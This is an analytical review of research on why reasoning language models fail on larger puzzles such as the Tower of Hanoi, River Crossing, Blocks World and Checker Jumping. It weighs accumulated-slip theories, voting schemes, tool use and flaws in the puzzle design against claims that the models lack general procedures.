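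A constant error rate per move also predicts that the first error would come at about the same place on every large puzzle, or if anything slightly later on larger ones, because a shorter puzzle ends before late errors can happen. But the first error sometimes came earlier on larger puzzles. Chance would produce some of these reversals. At R1's fitted rate, a solver would make its first error within 50 moves about 28% of the time and get past 100 moves without one about half the time.

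An error rate that rises with the size of the puzzle is some evidence against the theory that the models failed only through accumulated slips, but it does not show that they had no procedure. A person adding a long column of figures may also make more mistakes per figure than when adding a short one, because there is more to keep track of.

### The temperature-zero test

Language models normally choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the network assigns. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token. Some critics of the Apple study suggested that this random sampling caused the collapse, since a long answer gives many chances to draw a wrong token.

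Shojaee and colleagues tested whether sampling causes the collapse by running DeepSeek-R1 on their own servers, where they could control the temperature exactly. At the usual temperature of 1, R1 scored 18.2% with eight disks and collapsed at nine. At temperature zero, it collapsed at eight. R1 also did worse on Blocks World at temperature zero, failing at four blocks, where it had scored 44.1% with sampling. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse and may even delay it a little.

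The test is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that R1 would have solved the larger puzzles if it had not sampled each token at random. It is weaker evidence about whether sampling helps. The Tower of Hanoi prompt for a given number of disks is always the same, so at temperature zero a model should produce nearly the same answer every time, and twenty-five runs are close to a single attempt. A solver that succeeds 18% of the time will fail a single attempt 82% of the time, so one would expect failure at eight disks whether or not sampling makes any difference.

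Running the test at temperature zero does not remove all slips. A slight error in a network's internal calculation can make it assign the highest probability to a wrong move at step 60, even though it favors the right moves at steps 59 and 61. At temperature zero, it will make that mistake every time.

Shojaee and colleagues add that models also collapsed on much shorter puzzles, where accumulated slips matter less, such as River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves) and Checker Jumping with four checkers per side (24 moves). At the rate fitted to R1 on the Tower of Hanoi, a solver would complete these puzzles about 93% and 85% of the time, so slips at that rate cannot explain the failures. However, a move in River Crossing requires more checking than one in the Tower of Hanoi, and there is no reason to expect the same slip rate for both.

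### Slips that build up with length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed a version of the slip theory that does not assume a constant slip rate. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts in total. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.) The formula for independent slips fitted their data poorly.

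Their alternative starts from attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In a repetitive task, only a few earlier tokens matter at each step, but a network with slightly wrong parameters also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These contributions add up over a long text, and the model picks a wrong token only once the total deviation crosses some threshold. Because the same imperfect parameters apply throughout, mistakes at different steps are related, and the formula that assumes independent errors fails.

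From these assumptions they derive the accuracy *a* on a task of length *c*:

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*<sup>2</sup>)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. *r* is the base noise level, and *q* is roughly the number of kinds of wrong token that compete with the right one. When *q* = 2, the formula reduces to *a* = 1 − e<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>. Accuracy stays near 100% while *c* is small and then falls quickly.

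The table fits both theories to R1's 18.2% at eight disks, counting length in moves and taking *q* = 2 purely for illustration.

| Disks | Moves | Constant rate of slips | Build-up with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% | over 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% | 96% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% | 55% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% (fitted) | 18% (fitted) |
| 9 | 511 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 1% |

The two theories' predictions differ most on small puzzles. The threshold theory is more realistic because it predicts near-perfect scores followed by a collapse, as in the Apple study.

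In their own Tower of Hanoi test, Raju and Netrapalli kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied the length of the answer by asking for only the first *c* moves. They scrambled the disks' labels so that a model couldn't recite a remembered solution, and the prompt gave a rule for choosing the disk. The rule uses the position of the last 1 in the binary form of the move number. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the solver moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, and the curve followed their formula. They take this as evidence that the collapse came from accumulated small errors, not from a failure of reasoning.

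The experimental design supports Raju and Netrapalli more than the fit does. Only the number of requested moves changed, so longer answers must have been enough to lower accuracy in these three models. But a formula with two adjustable numbers, fitted separately for each model and task, can follow many smooth curves, so a good fit does not show that noise in attention is the cause. They found that another version, in which the noise grows more slowly with length, fitted about as well, and they preferred theirs because the fitted values of *q* were easier to interpret.

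The formula also failed completely in one case, plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The authors suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they forced it to follow one method, the formula worked again. This result is also useful to the critics, since Shojaee and colleagues report inconsistency across sizes on the Tower of Hanoi.

Their theory is consistent with the temperature-zero test, because it places the error in the network's calculation, before any token is drawn. It fits early mistakes less well. With the values used in the table, only about one attempt in 200 would go wrong in the first 50 moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues regularly found first errors there. The noise could already be high when the answer begins, because the working that precedes it may be longer on a larger puzzle and contain more abandoned lists, but neither study measured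 this.

### Splitting the answer into short requests

If output length is the problem, shorter answers should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles of three to ten disks, with ten trials at each size. They asked the model for a fixed number of moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached, and repeated this until it finished or made a mistake. No response came near the output limit.

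The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks. Its token use per request rose with puzzle size while it was succeeding and fell when it was failing. The paper interprets the fall as a sign that the model implicitly recognised the task as hopeless. If so, Lawsen's explanation doesn't easily apply here, because the model no longer had to produce a long answer. However, an average over failed attempts is a mixed measure, because attempts that end early contribute only their opening requests.

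They also had two copies of the model take turns, with a shared memory. Each copy had to work out the current position from the other's latest moves and then propose the next few. This did worse, and the pair began to struggle at four disks, which can be solved in only fifteen moves. In most trials they made no illegal moves but looped forward and back without reaching the goal, using large numbers of tokens.

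The first experiment shows that the output cap was not the only cause of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure near eight disks. The authors attribute the collapse partly to "cognition limitations", but the experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, for two reasons.

A full eight-disk solution still needs 255 correct moves in a row, even when they are split over several requests. Splitting removes the output cap and may reduce the noise that Raju and Netrapalli describe, but it doesn't correct a wrong move. If Gemini 2.5 Pro slipped at the rate fitted to R1, it would solve eight disks 18% of the time with or without the split. Ten trials are too few to distinguish that rate from zero, because a solver with an 18% success rate would fail all ten about one time in seven.

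The comparison also has no proper baseline. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compared their results with those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which they estimated by eye from the Apple paper's plots. They did not run Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same puzzles in a single response, so their data don't show how much the splitting helped or hurt. It may have hurt, because a model that starts again from the middle of the puzzle has to work out which stage of the solution it is in, while a model writing one long list can look back at what it was doing.

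The two-model result is harder to explain by slips, because fifteen moves are too few for rare mistakes to matter and the pair mostly broke no rules. They seem to have lacked a way to decide which legal move led towards the goal. That looks more like a missing procedure than anything in the single-response tests, though the two-model setup could also be the cause. Gemini had to reconstruct the position from the other model's moves, and a solver that gets the position slightly wrong can keep making sensible moves without getting closer to the goal.

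*LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, divides the task more finely. The prompt describes the best strategy, and in one condition the model sees only the current position and produces one move and the resulting position. Because the model never sees its earlier working, mistakes there cannot mislead it, and the formula for independent slips becomes a fair description of the task.

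Majority voting can correct most slips if they are independent. If a model is wrong once in 150 moves, and a program asks it for each move three times and takes the majority answer, the majority will be wrong only about once in 7,500 moves. The chance of solving eight disks would rise from 18% to about 97%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a similar scheme of one-step requests and voting to complete more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves, which takes at least 20 disks, without a mistake. The paper points out that one error in a thousand steps, though excellent on an ordinary benchmark, makes failure inevitable over many thousands of steps.

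Voting works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A model with a fixed misconception about some kind of position would give the same wrong answer each time, and that answer would win the vote. The million correct moves therefore show that the remaining mistakes on single steps were mostly slips that voting can remove. But in that system an outside program tracked the position and prompted the model for each move in turn, whereas a model writing one long answer has to do that work itself.

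## Carrying out a known procedure and finding a solution

The critics' third premise is that a solver with a general procedure would not collapse as the puzzles grow, so it matters how much of the million-move run the outside program carried out. A person can work out the rule for the Tower of Hanoi alone, explain it correctly after reading it in a book, or follow it for a thousand moves without a mistake, but being able to do one of these does not guarantee the others. A ten-line computer program can follow the rule for any number of moves without having discovered it.

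The main experiment by Shojaee and colleagues required a model to find a method and carry it out in full, but the simulator scored only the list of moves, so a score of zero could come from a failure at either stage. Several later experiments remove one of these demands to test whether the failure disappears.

### The algorithm in the prompt

In the most direct test of this kind, Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for a solution to the usual prompt and told the model that it could use the algorithm as a scratchpad. They expected this to help, because finding a solution should take much more computation than following one. But on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes as before.

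Critics objected that the models had probably memorised the famous recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so supplying it gave them nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues responded by adding Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar and takes fewer moves. They argue that if memorisation explained the Tower of Hanoi result, supplying the algorithm should have helped with Checker Jumping, but it did not. They conclude that the models are weak at carrying out steps consistently as well as at discovering a strategy.

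The Tower of Hanoi result is weak evidence for the third premise, because a model that already knew the method and made errors at a steady rate would score no better with the method in its prompt. It is good evidence that these models could not reliably follow explicit instructions for hundreds of steps, which is a serious defect but not the same as relying on a shortcut.

The Checker Jumping test is also weaker than it looks, because the algorithm in the prompt still requires the model to search for the solution, which a supplied algorithm should make unnecessary. The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode generates only correct moves. It moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the others back on top. The Checker Jumping pseudocode is a backtracking search, which tries a legal move, continues from there, and goes back to try another if it gets stuck. With two checkers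 per side, someone who follows it by hand enters six useless positions on the way to the eight-move solution. Larger boards have many more dead ends.

Checker Jumping can be solved with a direct rule. *LEAD*, by Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé, describes three board patterns that make the puzzle unwinnable, and the model is told to make any legal move that avoids them. Shojaee and colleagues did not supply this rule, so their test can't show what a model would have done with a direct rule for the puzzle.

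The recursive recipe for the Tower of Hanoi is awkward to follow in writing because a model has to keep a record of unfinished calls in its own text, up to ten deep for ten disks. The odd/even rule needs only the current position and whether the smallest disk moved last. An easier rule like this might have delayed the collapse, but probably not for long. Raju and Netrapalli gave their models a rule that picks out the disk from the move number, and accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves.

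The study reports the test for only two of its four puzzles. The test would have been most informative on River Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely got past about the fourth move. Errors that early look much more like a failure to find a solution than a failure to keep executing one.

### Fifteen disks as a program

Opus and Lawsen instead removed the need to write out every move. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 for a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. The full solution takes 32,767 moves, but the models answered in under 5,000 tokens. Opus and Lawsen report "very high accuracy" without giving a number, and say in a footnote that they could not afford enough trials for a strong statistical result. They take the models' performance as further evidence that the models understood the solution.

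Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are standard and probably appear in the training data. The objection is fair, especially since a recursive program for 15 disks is the program for three disks with one number changed, so asking for 15 does not make the task harder. The result shows that the models could state a general procedure, but it is not evidence that they could have discovered one.

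The program isn't a shortcut even if a model remembered it, because it works for any number of disks. If the preliminary result holds up, at least some models whose accuracy collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi could write out a fully general method, so the conclusion that they had only patterns fitted to small puzzles is too strong.

It is still unclear whether a model that can recite a correct program for a puzzle follows that program when it chooses its moves or relies on some cruder habit. One way to test whether a model can find a solution, rather than recall one, would be to ask it for a program that solves a puzzle with newly invented rules and no published solution, then run the program at many sizes. Opus and Lawsen used a single familiar puzzle, which doesn't test that ability.

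### The dispute over tools

Shojaee and colleagues did not let models run the programs that the models could write, and their published paper gives several reasons. They wanted to assess how models understand a problem, explore possible solutions and carry out logical steps, and a known program from the training data would not show this. They compare the situation to an exam in which students have to integrate by hand. Software could give the answer instantly, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. They also cite the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who produces good replies in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language.

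Khan and colleagues take the opposite view, attributing the collapse to an "agentic gap" in which the apparent failure of reasoning comes from "an otherwise capable mind lacking the tools for action". They report that a model given tools got past the point where it had failed without them. The tool-using models they tested, including o4-mini and GPT-4o, showed behaviour ranging from simply running a procedure to noticing and correcting a flawed approach.

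The exam analogy works best for a model that calls a ready-made solver. A student who writes a correct integration program from scratch has shown a lot of skill, arguably more than one who integrates a single function by hand. A model that writes its own solver is closer to the student who writes the program, unless it copied the solver from memory, as it may well have done for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues seem to accept the general point, since they say that tools become valuable when no known code solves the problem and a model has to develop the code by reasoning.

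They also make an argument that seems weaker, that if a model can't reliably perform a long sequence of steps, we can't expect it to write complex code or coordinate several tools. But many programmers would fail to execute a thousand steps of their own code by hand. The Lua test, though flawed, also suggests that a model can have one ability without the other, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the program for 15 disks but almost never solved eight disks in text.

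The two sides are partly measuring different things. Khan and colleagues are right that a test without tools is artificial if the goal is to know whether a system will get the right answer at work. But the disagreement about shortcuts is mostly about what the network has learned, and tools make that hard to see because the interpreter executes every step perfectly whether or not the model could have. Success with tools therefore does not settle the disagreement, except where the model had to invent the method.

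### One move at a time

A model that writes out a long Tower of Hanoi solution also has to remember where every disk is. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) removed this burden by connecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 to a simulated version of the puzzle. The models could move the top disk from one peg to another or end the game. The program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. At every step, the model saw its full history of moves. The prompt showed the seven-move solution for three disks but gave no general rule.

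They went up to eight disks and compared the results with a baseline in which the models wrote the whole solution at once. With the environment, the models collapsed at smaller sizes than in the baseline, and they mostly failed by looping back to positions they had already visited. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated its earlier action there about 40% of the time.

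Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a player who moves at random. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). As the number of disks grew, the models' choices differed more from those of both players. Su and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models were following fixed patterns that happened to be right on small puzzles and wrong on large ones. They suggest that having a model write a whole solution at once may overstate its ability, because it can reproduce a memorised solution.

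The models' looping is some of the better evidence that they rely on learned patterns in the Tower of Hanoi. They could see the current position and that they had been there before, and they could not make an illegal move. Rare slips don't explain the looping, since a solver that knows the rule can always recover from a wrong move by applying the rule from the new position, or at worst by starting over.

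The evidence is also limited. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the results could change with another sample. If a model visits a position only once, its choice there will look like a fixed habit whatever produced it, so part of the distance from random play may come from the small amount of data. Fixed behaviour isn't a fault in itself, since a perfect player does the same thing every time. The environment tests used versions of the models that do not write extended working, so they provide little evidence about reasoning models, although the paper suggests that something similar might happen in them.

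### What the million-move system supplied

The model in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al.) also made one move at a time, and it solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves. It was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, so the task evidently did not require reinforcement learning for long reasoning.

Every request contained only a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting position, and the program put both into the next request. So the model never had to find the method, decide how to divide up the task, or remember anything from one move to the next. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate what they call execution from "insights", the ability to come up with a plan. They mention that the strategy they supplied is the one models most often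 propose when they aren't given one. This supports Opus and Lawsen's claim that models can state a procedure, but again does not show whether they could have found it without the many descriptions online.

The program asked for each move at least three times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If the model gets a single move right with probability *p*, and all its errors agree on one wrong answer (the worst case for voting), the right answer wins the vote with probability

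1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *k* is the required lead. For a model that errs once in a thousand moves, a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of finishing a million moves. A lead of two gives about 35%, and a lead of three about 99.9%. The lead that a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its length, so a task a thousand times longer would need only a few more votes per move.

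The program also discarded replies that were too long or broke the required format, and asked again. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model's short replies were wrong about once in a thousand times, but replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, apparently because the model had become confused and kept going. Discarding replies had less effect on the average error rate than on moves where two separate replies were both wrong, which can make the vote pick the wrong answer. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

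In this study, the error rate for a single isolated move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, whereas models in the Apple study seemed to make more errors per move on larger puzzles. The positions in a large puzzle are therefore probably no harder to act on, and the extra errors in ordinary responses probably come from something about the long response, such as earlier text that interferes with later moves.

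The other finding comes from comparing this study with the one by Su and colleagues. In both, a model without extended reasoning saw the position and made one move. With a strategy in the prompt it almost never erred, and without one it went in circles. The comparison isn't clean, because the studies used different models and Su and colleagues also showed the model its whole history. But it suggests that some models could have stated the rule but didn't use it to choose moves unless it was in the prompt, so they had the procedure only in a rather weak sense.

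### Steps on which the votes agree on a wrong answer

In March 2026, Pushkin and Abbé, of EPFL and Apple, extended this kind of test to newer models and to Checker Jumping. They supplied the strategy in the prompt and allowed no tools. They tested o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at low reasoning effort, and thinking versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models generally did better when they made one move per request than when they gave a complete solution in one response. GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger puzzles, where it did better when it could make as many moves as it liked before restarting from its latest position.

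On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to 12 disks, so voting could correct its errors. On Checker Jumping, most moves were almost error-free, but a few went wrong more than half the time. These errors were consistent, so extra votes only confirmed the wrong answer. With plain voting, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers per side and in 16% with 12. GPT-5.2's success rate did not fall steadily as the puzzle grew. It was 20% with 13 checkers per side, 100% with 14, and 96% with 16.

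The models usually failed by choosing the right move and then writing down the new row of checkers incorrectly. With 13 checkers per side, the row has 27 places, and long stretches hold the same letter. In the examples Pushkin and Abbé show, o4-mini dropped one red checker from a long run of reds, and GPT-5.2 added a blue one to a run of blues. Different models had trouble at largely different points. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that labeling each checker separately, like the numbered disks in the Tower of Hanoi, would remove much of the problem, but they have not tested this.

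Neither side of the dispute predicted this sort of failure. The model applied the right rule and then miscopied the result, so the error doesn't look like a heuristic shortcut in the sense used here. It also recurs at the same step, unlike the random slips in the earlier calculations. A grader who saw only the final score would record a collapse, and a critic might attribute it to a missing procedure.

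Pushkin and Abbé's method improves results by having the model forecast further ahead. When the model's votes disagree, it also forecasts eight moves at a time, and the program combines forecasts that begin at different positions. On the hardest move with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when asked to start from that position, and every time when asked to start two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved 13 checkers per side in 76% of runs, and GPT-5.2 solved 17 per side, which takes 323 moves, in 80%. But o4-mini used about seven million tokens for the 195 moves with 13 checkers per side, or roughly 36,000 per move.

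So later models could go further than the ones Shojaee and colleagues tested, at least with the help of a strategy and a program. These results don't show what GPT-5.2 would do alone at a higher reasoning setting, and they can't settle the disagreement between Bubeck and Kambhampati about models released since.

### Puzzles without a recipe

None of these experiments tests the ability to find a solution, since the models either had the method in the prompt or could have remembered it. Puzzles for which no short rule gives the next move are a better test. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) uses pencil-and-paper logic puzzles and checks the solutions automatically. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 27.3% of the puzzles when it had to answer directly.

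The benchmark also has an "agentic" mode, in which a model can check its partial work and correct its course. Models without extended thinking gained up to 30 percentage points in this mode. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking gained only 4.8 points on a set of 84 puzzles, from 28.6% to 33.3%, a difference of four puzzles that could easily be chance. Extended thinking may already do some of the checking that the agentic mode adds. The 28.6% direct score still means that finding solutions was hard for a strong model of early 2026, whether because it relied on patterns or because the searches were long.

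The largest change has come on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. By ARC Prize's figures, scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. The benchmark therefore no longer supports the argument, made in 2025, that reasoning models could not work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples.

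The rise also counts against the simplest version of the shortcut theory, in which models recite solutions they have seen, because each task has its own rule and a stored answer to one doesn't help with another. But a model can become familiar with a kind of puzzle without having seen the test. Developers have known the format for more than a year and can generate as many practice grids as they want. A model that has learned several hundred common transformations and can combine them might score very highly without having a method that would work on a different kind of puzzle. Human solvers also use familiar transformations, such as rotation and symmetry, so it isn't obvious that this would disqualify the model.

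The ARC-AGI-2 score is even weaker evidence of how well a model carries out long procedures, because the answer to each task is a single grid, far shorter than the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. A model could infer rules very well and still lose track of its place when it has to apply one a thousand times.

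## Unsolvable puzzles and the measurement of difficulty

In the Apple study, the larger versions of River Crossing in the first paper were unsolvable. The puzzle should otherwise have been the study's best test of whether a model can find a solution, because it requires some searching and its answers at small sizes are far too short for output limits to matter.

### Why six pairs cannot cross

An actor may not be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too, but actors may be together without agents, and agents without actors. The boat can't travel empty, so someone has to row it back.

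Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, traces the puzzle to a collection by Alcuin from about 800 AD, in which three couples cross a river in a boat for two and no husband will let his wife be with other men in his absence. The Apple version replaces the wives with actors and the husbands with agents. Efimova proves that a boat for two is enough for up to three couples, that four or five couples need a boat for three, and that six or more need a boat for four, which is enough for any number of couples.

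Her proof lists the positions a solver can reach, but the reason for the limit of five can be worked out in a few steps:

1. When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs.
2. During this middle stage, a boat for three can take one pair across and then has to bring one pair back, which gains nothing. A third passenger would split up another pair.
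3. The best way into the middle stage is for three agents to cross together and join their three actors, who are already on the far bank. The boat must then return with a pair, which leaves two pairs across.
4. The middle stage ends when all the agents still on the left bank leave in one boatload, so there can be at most three of them. Two pairs across and three still to come make five.

With six pairs, four agents would still be on the left bank, and the boat has only three seats. Efimova's formula gives 17 positions reachable from the start in this case, out of 38 safe ones (counting people by role, not by name), and the goal is not among the 17. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports the same limits from its own analysis and finds that a four-seat boat works for every number of pairs it tested, up to ten.

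### Impossible cases scored as failures

Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs. The first version of their paper included puzzles with six or more pairs, although an appendix gave the range for that boat as "N ≤ 5". Those larger puzzles have no solution, so every answer scored zero, as would a correct reply that the puzzle was unsolvable. The prompt included the question "How should they cross the river?", which implies that they can.

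Opus and Lawsen were right about the mistake but overstated what followed from it. They write that models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but they quote no output in which a model did so. A model that confidently submitted an illegal list would have received the same score. Either way, the zeros at these sizes are uninformative, and so are any drops in thinking tokens. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* argues more broadly that people interpreting evaluations tend to overlook mundane explanations in favour of the hypothesis they are testing.

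The revised Apple paper keeps only river-crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this does not affect their conclusion, because the models' accuracy already collapses at three pairs. This is a good reply. Three pairs can cross in 11 trips with a two-person boat, and the answer takes a few hundred tokens at most, so neither of the main objections to the experiment applies.

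But the remaining evidence is limited. The prompt's format example already solves the puzzle for two pairs, so only the puzzles with three, four and five pairs test whether a model can find a solution. The models were already failing at three pairs. They did badly on River Crossing, but it is hard to identify a complexity threshold in a puzzle they could solve only at the size shown in the prompt.

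### One hundred pairs in a boat for four

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who had also split the Tower of Hanoi into short requests, repeated the River Crossing test with only solvable puzzles. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro puzzles with 2 to 100 pairs and boats that held two, three or four people, and ran ten trials of each combination. They reused the Apple prompts with minor changes.

The model had little trouble with any of the puzzles that used a boat for two or four, and it reliably solved the one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four or five pairs and a boat for three, especially with five. The paper concludes that the models' former "Achilles' heel" is now one of their most reliable strengths.

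The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat that holds four makes the puzzle easy. Pair 1 can take the other pairs across one at a time, coming back after each trip until the last pair is over. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so no trip can break the rule. This takes *N* − 1 trips out and *N* − 2 trips back, or 2*N* − 3 in total, which is 197 for 100 pairs.

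Once a solver has found the ferry strategy, it has nothing left to search for. It can read which pair comes next off the last trip it wrote. Success at 100 pairs is therefore good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro can repeat a simple scheme about 200 times without error, but hardly any evidence that it can search. The result does weaken the idea that long answers alone make the model fail, since the same team found that it consistently failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes 255 moves.

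The ferry is also a good example of a shortcut. With four seats it works for any number of pairs, but with three it fails, because the boat has room for only one pair and has to bring someone back. A solver that used only the ferry would pass every test with a boat for four and might appear to have mastered the puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro did solve some puzzles that the ferry can't, including three pairs in a boat for two, so it didn't rely on the ferry alone. Still, its weakest results came on puzzles where the ferry doesn't work.

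The retest also can't show how much the impossible puzzles distorted the original results, because it used a different model. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved three pairs easily, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rarely got past the fourth trip. The three-pair puzzle was solvable in both studies, so the difference must come from the model, or perhaps from the small changes to the prompt, rather than from removing the unsolvable puzzles. Testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four and five pairs with the new prompts would have been more useful than testing Gemini on 100.

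### Size and the number of moves

The Apple study measured difficulty by the size of the puzzle, *N*, and by what it calls compositional depth, the number of moves in a solution. Neither works well for River Crossing:

| Pairs | Seats | Trips | Safe positions | Gemini 2.5 Pro in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 | little trouble |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 44 | little trouble |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 92 | struggled |
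| 5 | 3 | 11 | 188 | struggled most |
| 100 | 4 | 197 | about 8 × 10<sup>30</sup> | reliable |

The number of trips is for the shortest solution with up to five pairs, and for the ferry with 100. The number of safe positions treats each person as distinct and takes into account which side the boat is on. Four pairs need fewer trips than three because they have a bigger boat, so even the number of trips does not rise steadily with *N*.

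Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy fell within each type of puzzle as solutions grew longer, but models did better on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with fairly long solutions than on River Crossing puzzles with much shorter ones. They therefore say they use complexity mainly to follow a model's behaviour within one type of puzzle, not to compare types.

Later work still measures difficulty by size alone. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles, each with one adjustable parameter. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a threshold, which they define as the point where accuracy drops most steeply. They hypothesize that a model's accuracy should fall gradually if it uses a real algorithm and abruptly if it relies on heuristics.

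That hypothesis conflicts with their own account of the Tower of Hanoi, where they use the formula for independent errors to explain a sharp collapse in accuracy. The formula also describes a solver that has a perfect algorithm but occasionally makes an error, so an abrupt drop in accuracy on this puzzle does not favour either theory.

### The number of choices at each move

Opus and Lawsen argue that the number of moves confuses carrying out a solution with finding one. They compare two of the puzzles:

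| Puzzle | Solution length | Branching factor | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 | 1 | constant per move |
| Blocks World | proportional to *N* | proportional to *N*<sup>2</sup> | linear for a near-shortest solution, NP-hard for the shortest |

The branching factor is the number of options a solver has to consider at each move. A problem is NP-hard if, as far as anyone knows, no method solves every large case of it quickly. If difficulty depends on these properties rather than on the number of moves, it isn't surprising that a model could make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, which requires no decisions, and still fail a much shorter puzzle.

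The comparison holds for the Tower of Hanoi only if the solver knows the rule. Without it, almost every position has two or three legal moves. The Blocks World figure instead counts legal moves, and does so for a version that allows any number of stacks. The Apple puzzle has three stacks, so a solver can move the top block of each stack to either of the other two, which gives at most six legal moves however many blocks there are.

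Shojaee and colleagues answer a similar argument about River Crossing. They accept that it generally has more options per move than the Tower of Hanoi, but say that such asymptotic comparisons describe how difficulty grows as puzzles become very large, and do not hold at the small sizes where the models' accuracy collapsed. They say the search for an 11-trip solution to River Crossing covers a vastly smaller space than the search for a 255-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi.

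River Crossing with three pairs has 44 safe positions, some of them unreachable, while Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561. A patient person could explore all of River Crossing at this size on a sheet of paper. A model with a reliable search method should therefore solve it, and Claude's failure there is still one of the stronger results in the critics' favour.

Their reply doesn't fully answer the point about the Tower of Hanoi, though. The rule for the next move is as simple for eight disks as for eight hundred, so its simplicity is not an asymptotic property. A solver that knows the rule doesn't need to search, so the size of the search space doesn't affect how hard the puzzle is for that solver.

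### The fewest moves in Blocks World

Opus and Lawsen also found that the Blocks World prompt required the shortest sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal. A model that followed its instructions might therefore have worked on a much harder problem than the one it was graded on.

The smallest case with two full stacks shows the difference between finding a solution and finding the shortest one. Stack 1 has A below B, stack 2 has C below D, and stack 3 is empty. The goal is a single stack in stack 1's place, with D at the bottom, then B, C and A. A solver that moves B and then A to the empty stack can finish in eight moves. The shortest solution takes seven: B goes on top of D, A goes to the empty stack, B goes on top of A, and then D, B, C and A go to the goal in turn. Either answer passes, but to confirm that seven is the minimum, a model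 also has to rule out a six-move solution.

This could have made the models use more tokens, but it could not have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The appeal to NP-hardness is even weaker, because it concerns arbitrary arrangements of blocks, whereas the Apple puzzles used one regular arrangement at each size. The seven-move method above extends to every even number of blocks. It moves the first stack to the empty space in its original order, by way of the second stack, and then takes blocks from the two stacks alternately. This requires 2*N* − 1 moves and no search.

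The first version of the Checker Jumping prompt also asked for the minimum number of moves, but this requirement made no difference. Checkers can't move backward, and every red checker and every blue checker must pass each other by a jump, so every solution has exactly *N*<sup>2</sup> jumps and 2*N* slides, which is the minimum. The models still failed the puzzle at four checkers per side.

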